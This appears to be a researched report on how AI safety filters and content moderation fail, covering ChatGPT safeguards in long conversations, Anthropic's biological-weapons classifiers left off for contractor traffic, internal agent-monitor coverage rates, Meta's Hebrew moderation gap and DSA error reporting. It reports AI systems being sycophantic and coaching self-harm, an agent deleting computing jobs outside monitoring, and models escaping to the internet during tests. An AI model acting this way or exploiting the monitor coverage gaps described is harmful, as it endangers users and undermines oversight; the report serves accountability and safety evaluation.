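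The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The same report puts acceptable answers about suicide at 91%, up from 77%. Together, these figures would mean the model is safer in long conversations than in general, so they probably come from different tests. Without a comparable figure for short conversations, it is unclear whether the gap between short and long conversations has closed.

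OpenAI's methods have since addressed the problem more directly. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes meant to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds gradually.

The GPT-5.5 scores measure the model alone, without the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to test whether training holds up, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous messages the classifiers miss or what happens to the ones they flag.

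### The lawsuits

The Raines' original complaint accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, but their amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the death was a tragedy but "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law. The case appears to be undecided.

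In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a case in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The states also allege that it coached users to kill themselves.

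The states are suing under consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026) and want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Two days after the states filed, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

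OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026.

Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe when it is not. What OpenAI told the public, and when, matters to this deception claim. The August 2025 post could help the company in cases where people used ChatGPT afterwards, though few teenagers are likely to have read it. It helps OpenAI's opponents in cases about earlier use, and the Raines' lawyers quote it as an admission.

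### A test by conversation length

To measure how conversation length affects the safeguards, a developer could take a fixed set of messages about self-harm and place each one at different points in conversations, for example as the user's 1st, 50th, 200th and 1,000th message. Graders would judge only the reply to that message, because a score for the whole conversation would fall with length even if the safeguards did not weaken. A model that gives an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time will do so at least once in about 1% of conversations with 10 replies and about 26% of those with 300.

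The earlier messages should vary too. They could be about homework in one version and grow steadily more despairing in another. If only the despairing version weakened the model's safeguards, the cause would be the conversation's mood or subject rather than its length. Sending harmless messages at the same points in the conversation would show whether a model stays safe only by refusing everything.

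The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose acceptable answers fall from 95% at the first message to 90% at the 200th. With 400 conversations at each depth, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 9 percentage points. With 100, it is about −2 to 12, so the developer could not be sure that there was a drop.

The classifier needs its own results at each conversation depth, with recall and the false positive rate reported separately for text and images. Some of the images should look harmless alone but alarming after the preceding conversation. The last part is a drill in which staff would send a series of flagged messages through the live system and record whether anyone responded, and how quickly.

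OpenAI could have run the first part before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. If answers got worse as conversations grew longer, it could have limited how much of an old conversation the model reads, or moved sensitive conversations to a safer model, which it did later. Parents and schools would have had a specific reason to worry about a teenager who spent hours a day with the chatbot. Nobody can know whether any of this would have saved Adam Raine, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death.

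Testing the model in long conversations would not have corrected the 0% score or sent the 377 flags to a person. Simulated users also poorly reproduce months of real distress spread over many chats, with a memory feature that carries details between them. In a post about a different system, an internal model that works alone for long periods, OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" real use. OpenAI released that model to a few people under monitoring and paused access when problems appeared. ChatGPT already had millions of users and a classifier that allegedly flagged one of them more than 20 times a week, so monitoring could have helped only if OpenAI had also assigned someone to act on those flags.

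## Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and the traffic they did not cover

According to the Raines' lawyers, ChatGPT's classifier flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and nobody acted on them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a more basic problem, because for 11 months they did not run on traffic that reached the company's models by one route. Accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because they measure how a filter performs when it is running.

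### How the filters came to be off

The filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people who have a basic scientific education significant help with them. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude without safeguards scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, although every participant made critical errors.

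Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the classifiers had not covered the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors on these platforms talk to a model and rate its answers to help train it. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

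The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The transcripts still existed, but nothing marked the suspicious ones or passed them to a reviewer.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for people with basic technical training who want to make known types of weapon. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack the model to find its weaknesses. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), recounts a different kind of abuse, in which contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview.

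The contractors' models had presumably still been trained to refuse dangerous requests. But Anthropic built the classifiers because widely known jailbreaks get around that training in most AI models.

### Reading 11 months of traffic afterwards

Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Constantin reports the results. The red-teaming figure below is calculated from them by subtraction.

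| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62. According to the blog post, Anthropic reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated interaction, and that a handful of exchanges would not be enough.

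The strength of this argument depends partly on who wrote the 62 transcripts. It is strong if 62 people wrote one each, but if one person wrote them all over two months, they would fit the pattern that Anthropic considers most dangerous. The contractors had enough access for a long project, since 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each.

The result also depends on the recall of Sonnet 5, the reviewing model, because any transcript it failed to flag was not among the 62. The table shows how likely a reviewer is to miss one misuse transcript, or all 30 from a longer project, assuming it catches each with the same probability and its mistakes are independent.

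| Reviewer's recall | Chance of missing a single transcript | Chance of missing all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | about 1 in a billion |
| 20% | 80% | about 1 in 800 |
| 5% | 95% | 21% |

Even a poor reviewer would probably notice something in a project that lasted for weeks, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. The review is much weaker evidence that no single useful conversation took place. Anthropic has said since 2025 that it isn't sure how much a short session could help. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks one conversation could matter a good deal if a would-be attacker is stuck on a particular problem.

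The independence assumption is also generous, because someone who disguised every request in the same way could escape the reviewer 30 times for the same reason. Sonnet 5 read only the human turns, whereas the classifiers normally check the answers too. A series of innocent-looking questions can draw out a dangerous answer, and a reviewer that sees only the questions might pass all of them. Spreading a project over many conversations could also hide it, if the reviewer judged each one separately. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days, because the steps towards a biological weapon may look harmless one at a time.

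Anthropic's experience with other monitors is a reason to measure recall instead of assuming it is high. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's system for spotting misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company, which has a second stage to remove false alarms. That stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a larger search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search had two stages and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review. The biology review flagged a far smaller share as high risk, which could mean that harmful requests were rare or that the reviewer had low recall.

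Anthropic could tell the difference by counting how many of the red-teamers' transcripts really contained harmful biological requests. Finding 378 would mean a recall of about 95% if there were 400 such transcripts, but about 19% if there were 2,000. This would only be an estimate, because red-teamers may write more blatantly or more deviously than a careful criminal, but readers would learn much more from it than from the 62 alone.

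Real misuse was plausible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps the last months of the gap.

### What Anthropic had said about the filters

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from the month the gap began, says that some users could have unfiltered access if their work required it. Anthropic would vet these users by hand, looking at their organisation and its security. Anthropic considered misuse of these exemptions unlikely, partly because of the vetting.

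The document's "coverage" figures concern topics, and it does not include the share of traffic that the classifiers read. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of items from one public set of questions related to dangerous weapons, 72.3% from a virology test, and all of those from an internal trial. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the public sets, because they leave out the most dangerous questions. On a test of known jailbreak techniques, the classifiers blocked 99.7%.

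Anthropic had written in a footnote that an outage of its output classifiers would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", and that it expected such outages to be rare. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, whereas the filters were off for the contractors every day for 11 months.

Anthropic also promised to keep an inventory of its models "across different surfaces" and to test whether the safeguards worked consistently on all its products. Either those checks missed the human-feedback platforms or the company didn't count the platforms as deployments. Both explanations are plausible, since Anthropic uses the platforms for training and doesn't sell them.

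The most misleading document is Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026. It lists users who were exempt from the filters. The table compares that list with what Anthropic disclosed in August.

| People with unfiltered access | Number | Who vetted them | On the public list in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a large life sciences company | up to 10,000 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Users of Claude Gov, on secret US networks | no fixed limit | US government | Yes |
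| Other exempt users | a few hundred | Anthropic | Yes |
| Contractors on human-feedback platforms | about 50,000 over 11 months | outside vendors | No |

This list omits the group with the weakest vetting, which was also much larger than any other group with a stated size. The report even describes how the rules had become stricter, with employees of large organisations needing individual exemptions since November 2025. It rates the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from these weapons as "very low but not negligible".

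Anthropic cut some passages from the public version for safety reasons, so the list may be incomplete. The missing passages probably did not mention the gap, however. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating from "very low" to "low", which suggests that it had not known about the problem in February and had made an honest mistake. Still, nothing in these documents pointed to the exemption, so the effect on readers was the same as if Anthropic had concealed it.

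The February report also says that Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers check for jailbreaks after the fact, because the results weren't actionable enough. A second system that didn't depend on the filters' settings might have detected the unfiltered conversations, but it is unclear whether offline monitoring would have covered the contractors' traffic.

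### The disclosure

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap. Mowshowitz points out that the August report contains a lot of alarming information the company did not have to release. In it, Anthropic gives the number of people and exchanges, explains the cause, admits that the vendors' screening was weak and corrects an earlier rating. Outsiders could hardly have found any of this, since they can't see which settings apply to a contractor's account.

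The disclosure came about four months after the gap closed and 15 months after it opened. For part of that time, the "very low" rating went uncorrected. The disclosure was easy to overlook because it was in subsection 4.5.8.2.2 of a 186-page report. Constantin notes that most news coverage led with the risk from misaligned AI.

Anthropic's conclusion about the 62 transcripts still rests on its own account. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed a different part of the August report and worked only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

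Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other mistakes of this kind. He would now take seriously the possibility that someone who claims to have bypassed the classifiers found a route where they weren't running. There is some evidence that Anthropic's problems can go unnoticed for months. In a letter about the models that reached the internet, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

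### What to report about coverage

A card for a filter should state the share of traffic that the filter checks. If a filter checks 90% of traffic and blocks 98% of the attacks it checks, it blocks about 88% of attacks overall, assuming that attacks are spread evenly across traffic. But someone who knows about an unfiltered route can send every attack through it, and the filter will block none of them. The card should therefore give the share for each route into the model as well as the average.

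The August report does this well for the monitors that check AI agents inside Anthropic. The security blog post lists the shares of traffic those monitors read. The last column below shows the calculated chance that random sampling would pick up at least one of 30 suspicious items.

| Internal traffic | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning from the most common agent software | all | 100% |
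| Other written reasoning where the model uses tools | 5% | 79% |
| Potentially harmful tool use by common coding agents | 25% | more than 99.9% |
| Other tool use through the internal API | 0.2% | 6% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.6% at most |

The table shows where a misbehaving agent would probably escape notice, but it has no row for traffic that the monitors never sample. The same blog post describes an employee whose AI use fell outside both logging and monitoring. An agent started by that employee's agent deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

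The card should also list every exemption, including those for training and testing accounts, and state how many people each one covers, who vetted them, and whether the system still logs what they do. Red-teamers may well need a model without filters, but that is no reason to stop logging, and most of the 50,000 contractors were probably not red-teamers. The developer doesn't have to name the companies or explain how to join them. Anthropic's February list gave useful numbers without naming the life sciences company.

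A list of exemptions contains only those the developer knows about, so the card also needs proof that the filter is on everywhere else. The simplest test is to choose a harmless prompt, set the filter to block it, and send it through every route each day from an ordinary user account on that route. The developer then checks that the filter blocked the prompt and that the log recorded it. Laboratory tests of the classifier would not be enough, because Anthropic's classifiers passed them. A daily test prompt on the human-feedback platforms would have gone through unblocked on the first day.

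Counting flags by route takes even less work. The classifier log for red-teamers' traffic on these platforms was empty for 11 months, even though Sonnet 5 later flagged their prompts in 378 transcripts.

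## Error rates by language: Meta's Hebrew gap and the EU's Digital Services Act

In May 2021, Meta had a classifier to detect hostile speech in Arabic on Facebook and Instagram, but none for Hebrew. The gap was similar to the one at Anthropic, whose filters did not run on one route into its models. That month, protests in East Jerusalem over the eviction of Palestinian families grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. People used Meta's platforms to report on the violence and to incite more of it.

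The gap became public because the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination of possible bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta hired BSR, a sustainability and human rights consultancy, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

### Wrongful removals in Arabic, missed posts in Hebrew

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic content at a much higher rate. In Hebrew, the larger problem was violating content that stayed up. BSR attributes this mostly to the missing Hebrew classifier and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence.

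Meta did have a classifier for Arabic, but BSR thought it was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifier was trained on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect. The classifier could therefore have scored well on Arabic overall while doing badly on the dialect of the people caught up in the fighting.

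A wrongful removal could add a strike to the user's account. Strikes made the user's other posts harder to find and stayed in place unless the user appealed. BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share their experiences as they happened. This mattered most for journalists and activists.

Missed content put people at risk because incitement to violence stayed online. It is hard to tell how much harm the lack of a Hebrew classifier caused. People told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis, but WhatsApp is encrypted, so a Hebrew classifier on Facebook would not have caught those messages. Meta also made both kinds of error in both languages, wrongly penalising some Israeli accounts and leaving up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

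BSR published no error rates because it judged Meta's data not good enough for detailed disclosure. It also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules, so some of the difference in detection could be due to what people posted. US law also contributed, since Meta's rules on dangerous organisations draw on American terrorism lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The review therefore indicates the direction of the errors in each language, but not their size.

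BSR found no sign of intentional bias. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". Error rates by language would have shown users and the Oversight Board where moderation was failing, though they would not settle whether any bias was intentional.

### What Meta changed

Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech by September 2022. Meta (2023) marked BSR's recommendation on it as complete, but did not report the classifier's recall or false positive rate. BSR had also asked Meta to consider a classifier for particular Arabic dialects. Meta chose instead to add software that recognises which dialect a post is in, and also marked that recommendation as complete.

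Meta increased its resources for moderating Hebrew after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 (Meta, 2024). In November 2024, three and a half years after the violence that BSR examined, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has not published a measurement.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, although its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. It dropped a recommendation to track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, because it had other priorities. Without that tracking, Meta can't tell whether it misses more hate speech against one group than against another.

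Critics doubt that the changes worked. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, says that two years after the review, Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine, while inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, an article archived by News Sniffer, also reports continuing problems. Meta may have improved a good deal since 2021, but the date it launched a classifier doesn't show how much the classifier catches.

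### What the Digital Services Act requires

US advertising law covers only the claims that a seller chooses to make, as the Workado and Evolv cases showed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further. Article 15 requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, whether or not they make claims about it. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

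This is the closest any public reporting law comes to requiring disclosure of failure domains. It already requires more than any of the four guard-model cards discussed earlier contains, since none of them has classification results for individual languages other than English. But the DSA itself doesn't define an error rate, and at first each platform chose its own measure.

### How Facebook calculated its error rate

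Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, uses an "automation overturn rate", the number of items Meta restored divided by the number its automated systems had acted on. Facebook's rate was 18.5% for German and 6.3% for Irish, one of the EU's smallest official languages.

Meta counts a removal as wrongful only if it discovers the mistake and reverses it, which often depends on an appeal. The lower error rate for Irish therefore doesn't show that Facebook's automated moderation is three times as reliable in Irish as in German. The same report gives the number of appeals for different kinds of removal. The figures below include removals by human moderators, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

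| Reason for removal | Items removed | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Share of removals restored | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 7.6% | 55% |

Hateful conduct and cybersecurity have the same share of restored removals, yet users won 12% of appeals in one category and 94% in the other. The shares match only because far fewer people appealed against cybersecurity removals. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 94% of all cybersecurity removals would have been mistakes. The real share is probably lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could be far above 2.5%. (Some of the appeals and restored items relate to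 removals from earlier periods, so these percentages are approximate.)

Languages can differ in the same way. The next table adds the number of moderators who speak each language, which Meta reports for Facebook and Instagram together. The numbers cover the second half of 2025 and come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), an analysis by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

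| Language | Facebook's automation overturn rate | Moderators who speak it |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20.6% | 2,961 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 1,923 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 2 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |

Estonian has a much lower rate than Spanish, perhaps because Facebook makes fewer mistakes in Estonian or because three moderators can't correct many of them. Maltese doesn't fit the second explanation, because it has the highest rate of all 24 languages and only one moderator. Meta gives no counts by language, so chance may also explain some of the differences. If the Maltese rate came from about 100 removals, the 95% interval would run from roughly 17% to 34%, which includes the rates for German and Spanish.

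Meta's overall overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram combined, 4.1%, is even less helpful. It is lower than Facebook's rate in any of the 24 languages, probably because it also includes closed accounts. Facebook's systems closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, most of which stayed closed, and removed 19 million posts and other pieces of content.

### Why appeals don't reveal missed content

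An overturn rate covers only content that a platform has acted on, so it doesn't count hateful posts that stay up. A classifier that flags only the most obvious cases can therefore have a lower overturn rate, even though it misses more hateful posts.

For the same reason, an overturn rate could not have revealed Meta's Hebrew gap. Meta had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, so there were no automatic removals by such a classifier to reverse. The rate would have been blank or, if someone had mistakenly entered zero, would have looked better than the Arabic rate.

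Appeals can provide some evidence of missed content if platforms count complaints from people who reported a post that was left up. Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed 190,252 items as a result, about one for every ten complaints. Meta acknowledged that these items were misses, but the overturn rate doesn't count them. The figure also excludes missed content that nobody reported.

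Some of these cases also reach outside bodies. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. The centre accused Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube of systematically failing to enforce their own rules on hate speech.

Estimating recall properly requires a sample of all posts, including those that no system flagged. If one post in 200 breaks the rules, a Maltese-speaking moderator reading 500 posts a day would need about 40 working days to find 100 violations.

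### The standard template

The EU has since introduced a standard template that includes recall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to publish their figures in spreadsheet files with fixed columns. Very large platforms' first reports in this format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, consists of 11 data files, including one on automated moderation.

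Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall by language for each type of moderation system, and explain the indicators they use. A post in several languages normally counts under the main language of the part that breaks the rules. A post that breaks the rules only through an image doesn't count under any language.

The template is a clear improvement on the overturn rate, but its instructions have a serious weakness. Platforms are asked to report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the items they missed. A platform has to decide which missed items to include, and the instructions don't specify how to find them.

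### The first template reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first template reports of eight social media platforms. The table gives overall figures for six of them. The last column was calculated for this report to show what kind of content each platform must have measured.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
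|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | less than 2% |
| YouTube (not adverts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

The calculation works because the three measures are connected. If they all describe the same items, the share that breaks the rules is

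share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For X, this share is 0.0116 ÷ (0.0135 + 0.0020), or about 0.75. Three-quarters of all posts on X can't plausibly break its rules, so X must have measured its systems on posts that were already suspicious. On Facebook, the share is 1% or less, which is much closer to ordinary traffic.

TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% is the clearest case. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. The match suggests that the recall figure is a share of only the violating content that TikTok found. Suppose TikTok found a million violating videos, 938,000 of them automatically, and missed another million. Its reported recall would still be 93.8%, but its true recall would be 46.9%.

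In the published figures, TikTok appears to catch nearly all violations and Facebook only half, possibly just because Facebook made a more honest attempt to count what it missed. If so, this would be a change since 2022, when BSR reported that Meta had no measure of missed content. Because a more honest count can make a platform look worse, other platforms have a reason to keep the more flattering definition for as long as the rules allow it.

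Facebook's accuracy of 100% and YouTube's of 98.9% are almost uninformative, because so few of the items break the rules. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube caught about one violation in 670, so the figure more likely reflects an unusual definition than its systems' real performance.

Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same items. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. The figures may be averages over several systems.

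Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its template report gave 91.8% for the second half. The later report included comments for the first time, and TikTok may have changed how it calculates accuracy, so its moderation didn't necessarily get worse.

### Who reported by language

Few platforms fully complied with the language requirement. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves on LinkedIn, saying in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

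Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content, so it used countries as a substitute. Country averages are a poor way to find the languages in which a system fails. Belgium has three official languages, and if a system worked well in French and Dutch but failed in German, the failure would barely change the Belgian average.

Platforms' error rates are not yet easy to compare. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), anyone can now easily compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. That may be true, although Trujillo and colleagues found large mismatches in those numbers too. The Danish centre concluded that mistakes, gaps and inconsistent reporting still prevent real transparency. A second round of template reports followed in August 2026, according to the content moderation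 company Checkstep.

The template would be much better with the clearer definitions and automatic pre-publication checks that Trujillo and colleagues recommend. A simple check could have caught Snapchat's impossible combination of figures, and a definition of recall that includes undetected content would have made TikTok's recall comparable with Facebook's.

### Arabic and Hebrew

Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language, so the DSA doesn't require error rates for them, even for posts by people who live in the EU. Meta's table for Facebook has rows for Maltese and Irish but not for Arabic, which many more people in the EU speak. If the DSA had been in force in May 2021, Meta could have complied without disclosing that it had no Hebrew classifier.

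A row for Arabic would still not be enough, because it would average over dialects, and BSR's concern was with Palestinian Arabic.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the worldwide precision of its enforcement averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures don't account for content that Meta missed, and they aren't broken down by language.

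### Other AI laws

The DSA applies to online services, not to a company that only sells a guard model. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems more directly, and its Article 13 comes close to requiring documentation of failure domains. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for specific groups of people.

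However, the supplier gives these instructions to the organisations that use the system and doesn't have to publish them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but a safety filter on a general chatbot is not on the list. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

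The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on severe risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it manages risks such as biological weapons, but it can describe its misuse filter without giving the filter's recall or false positive rate in English or any other language.

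## What a report on failure domains should contain

The laws covered so far leave a company largely free to choose what it measures and how it presents the results. Researchers have proposed more detailed formats, and five recent ones would require a developer to disclose quite different things. The imaginary guard model from the first section serves as a test case for these formats. It is 92.5% accurate overall, but in one dialect it catches only 20% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones.

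### What five formats would reveal about the guard

The EvalCards of Dhar and colleagues have fields for the languages tested, safety results with their metric, and outside risk assessments. The failing dialect is a form of English, so the developer would enter "English" and an overall score, which would hide the failure. Larger gaps are visible, however. The card that Dhar and colleagues filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model, lists 63 languages but has "N.A" in every safety field. Dhar and colleagues also want a clear procedure for challenging a card, with a named team and deadlines for replies.

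*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that assembles a record from published results and traces each score to the part of the benchmark and the metric behind it. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on the maths benchmark MATH is accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of a version called MATH-500. This structure suits failure domains well because a dialect could be one of these parts. But if the guard's developer never published the dialect result, the card would not contain it.

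*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety checklist for models that anyone can download. It has space for known failure modes, with the instruction "be specific", and for anything the developer did not test or tested too little. However, numbers are optional, so "less reliable in some dialects" would probably be accepted. The sample entry for harmful requests gives only a refusal rate of 95%, which is like reporting a classifier's recall without its false positive rate. Usefully, the checklist's results apply only to one release, and anyone who modifies the model has to test it again.

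Judge Cards document language models that decide whether an AI agent has broken a written policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a policy without changing its meaning and counted how many verdicts changed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the usual variation between runs. The researchers recommend a heatmap of such changes by domain, because most of the judges were unstable in different domains. But their template makes the heatmap optional and requires only 15 items per cell. The heatmap also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it would show no changes for a judge that misread every dialect prompt in the same way.

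The Judge Card also combines its measures into a single score, which can mislead. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54, or "fragile", although rewording the policy changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. It lost points because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases, and the formula counts that share no matter how few verdicts changed.

*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) proposes Fairness Cards, which come closest to what a deployer needs. Each card has eight mandatory fields. Developers would have to name the groups they tested, include combinations such as gender and religion, report uncertainty and justify their thresholds. If the data is private, they would have to state what they are withholding, why, and who has had access. The cards are designed for systems that generate text or images,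 so the developer of a safety classifier would have to replace measures such as stereotype rates with recall and the false positive rate.

| Format | Results by domain | Numbers | Untested areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Languages listed, but safety scores need not be split | One score per safety test | Visible as "N.A" |
| Evaluation Cards | Only if already published | Whatever the publisher reported | Missing information flagged |
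| Safety checklist | Described in words | Optional | Has its own field |
| Judge Cards | Optional heatmap | Changed verdicts | No field |
| Fairness Cards | Mandatory for chosen groups | Metrics with uncertainty | Out-of-scope uses only |

An experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues shows why a report should say where its test items come from. They gave one model four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women. In the worst-scoring group, stereotyped keywords appeared in 4% of personnel memos and 23% of story continuations. An auditor with a 5% limit would have passed the model on the memos and failed it on the stories.

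*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) recommends that model cards report how often a model helps with harmful requests in each domain, with a confidence interval, instead of giving one safety score. The five open models tested helped, on average, with 14.7% of harmful requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. Even a single domain can be too broad for one rate. Within labour abuses, the rate was 0% for exploiting migrants and 84.4% for monitoring workers.

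### A one-page form

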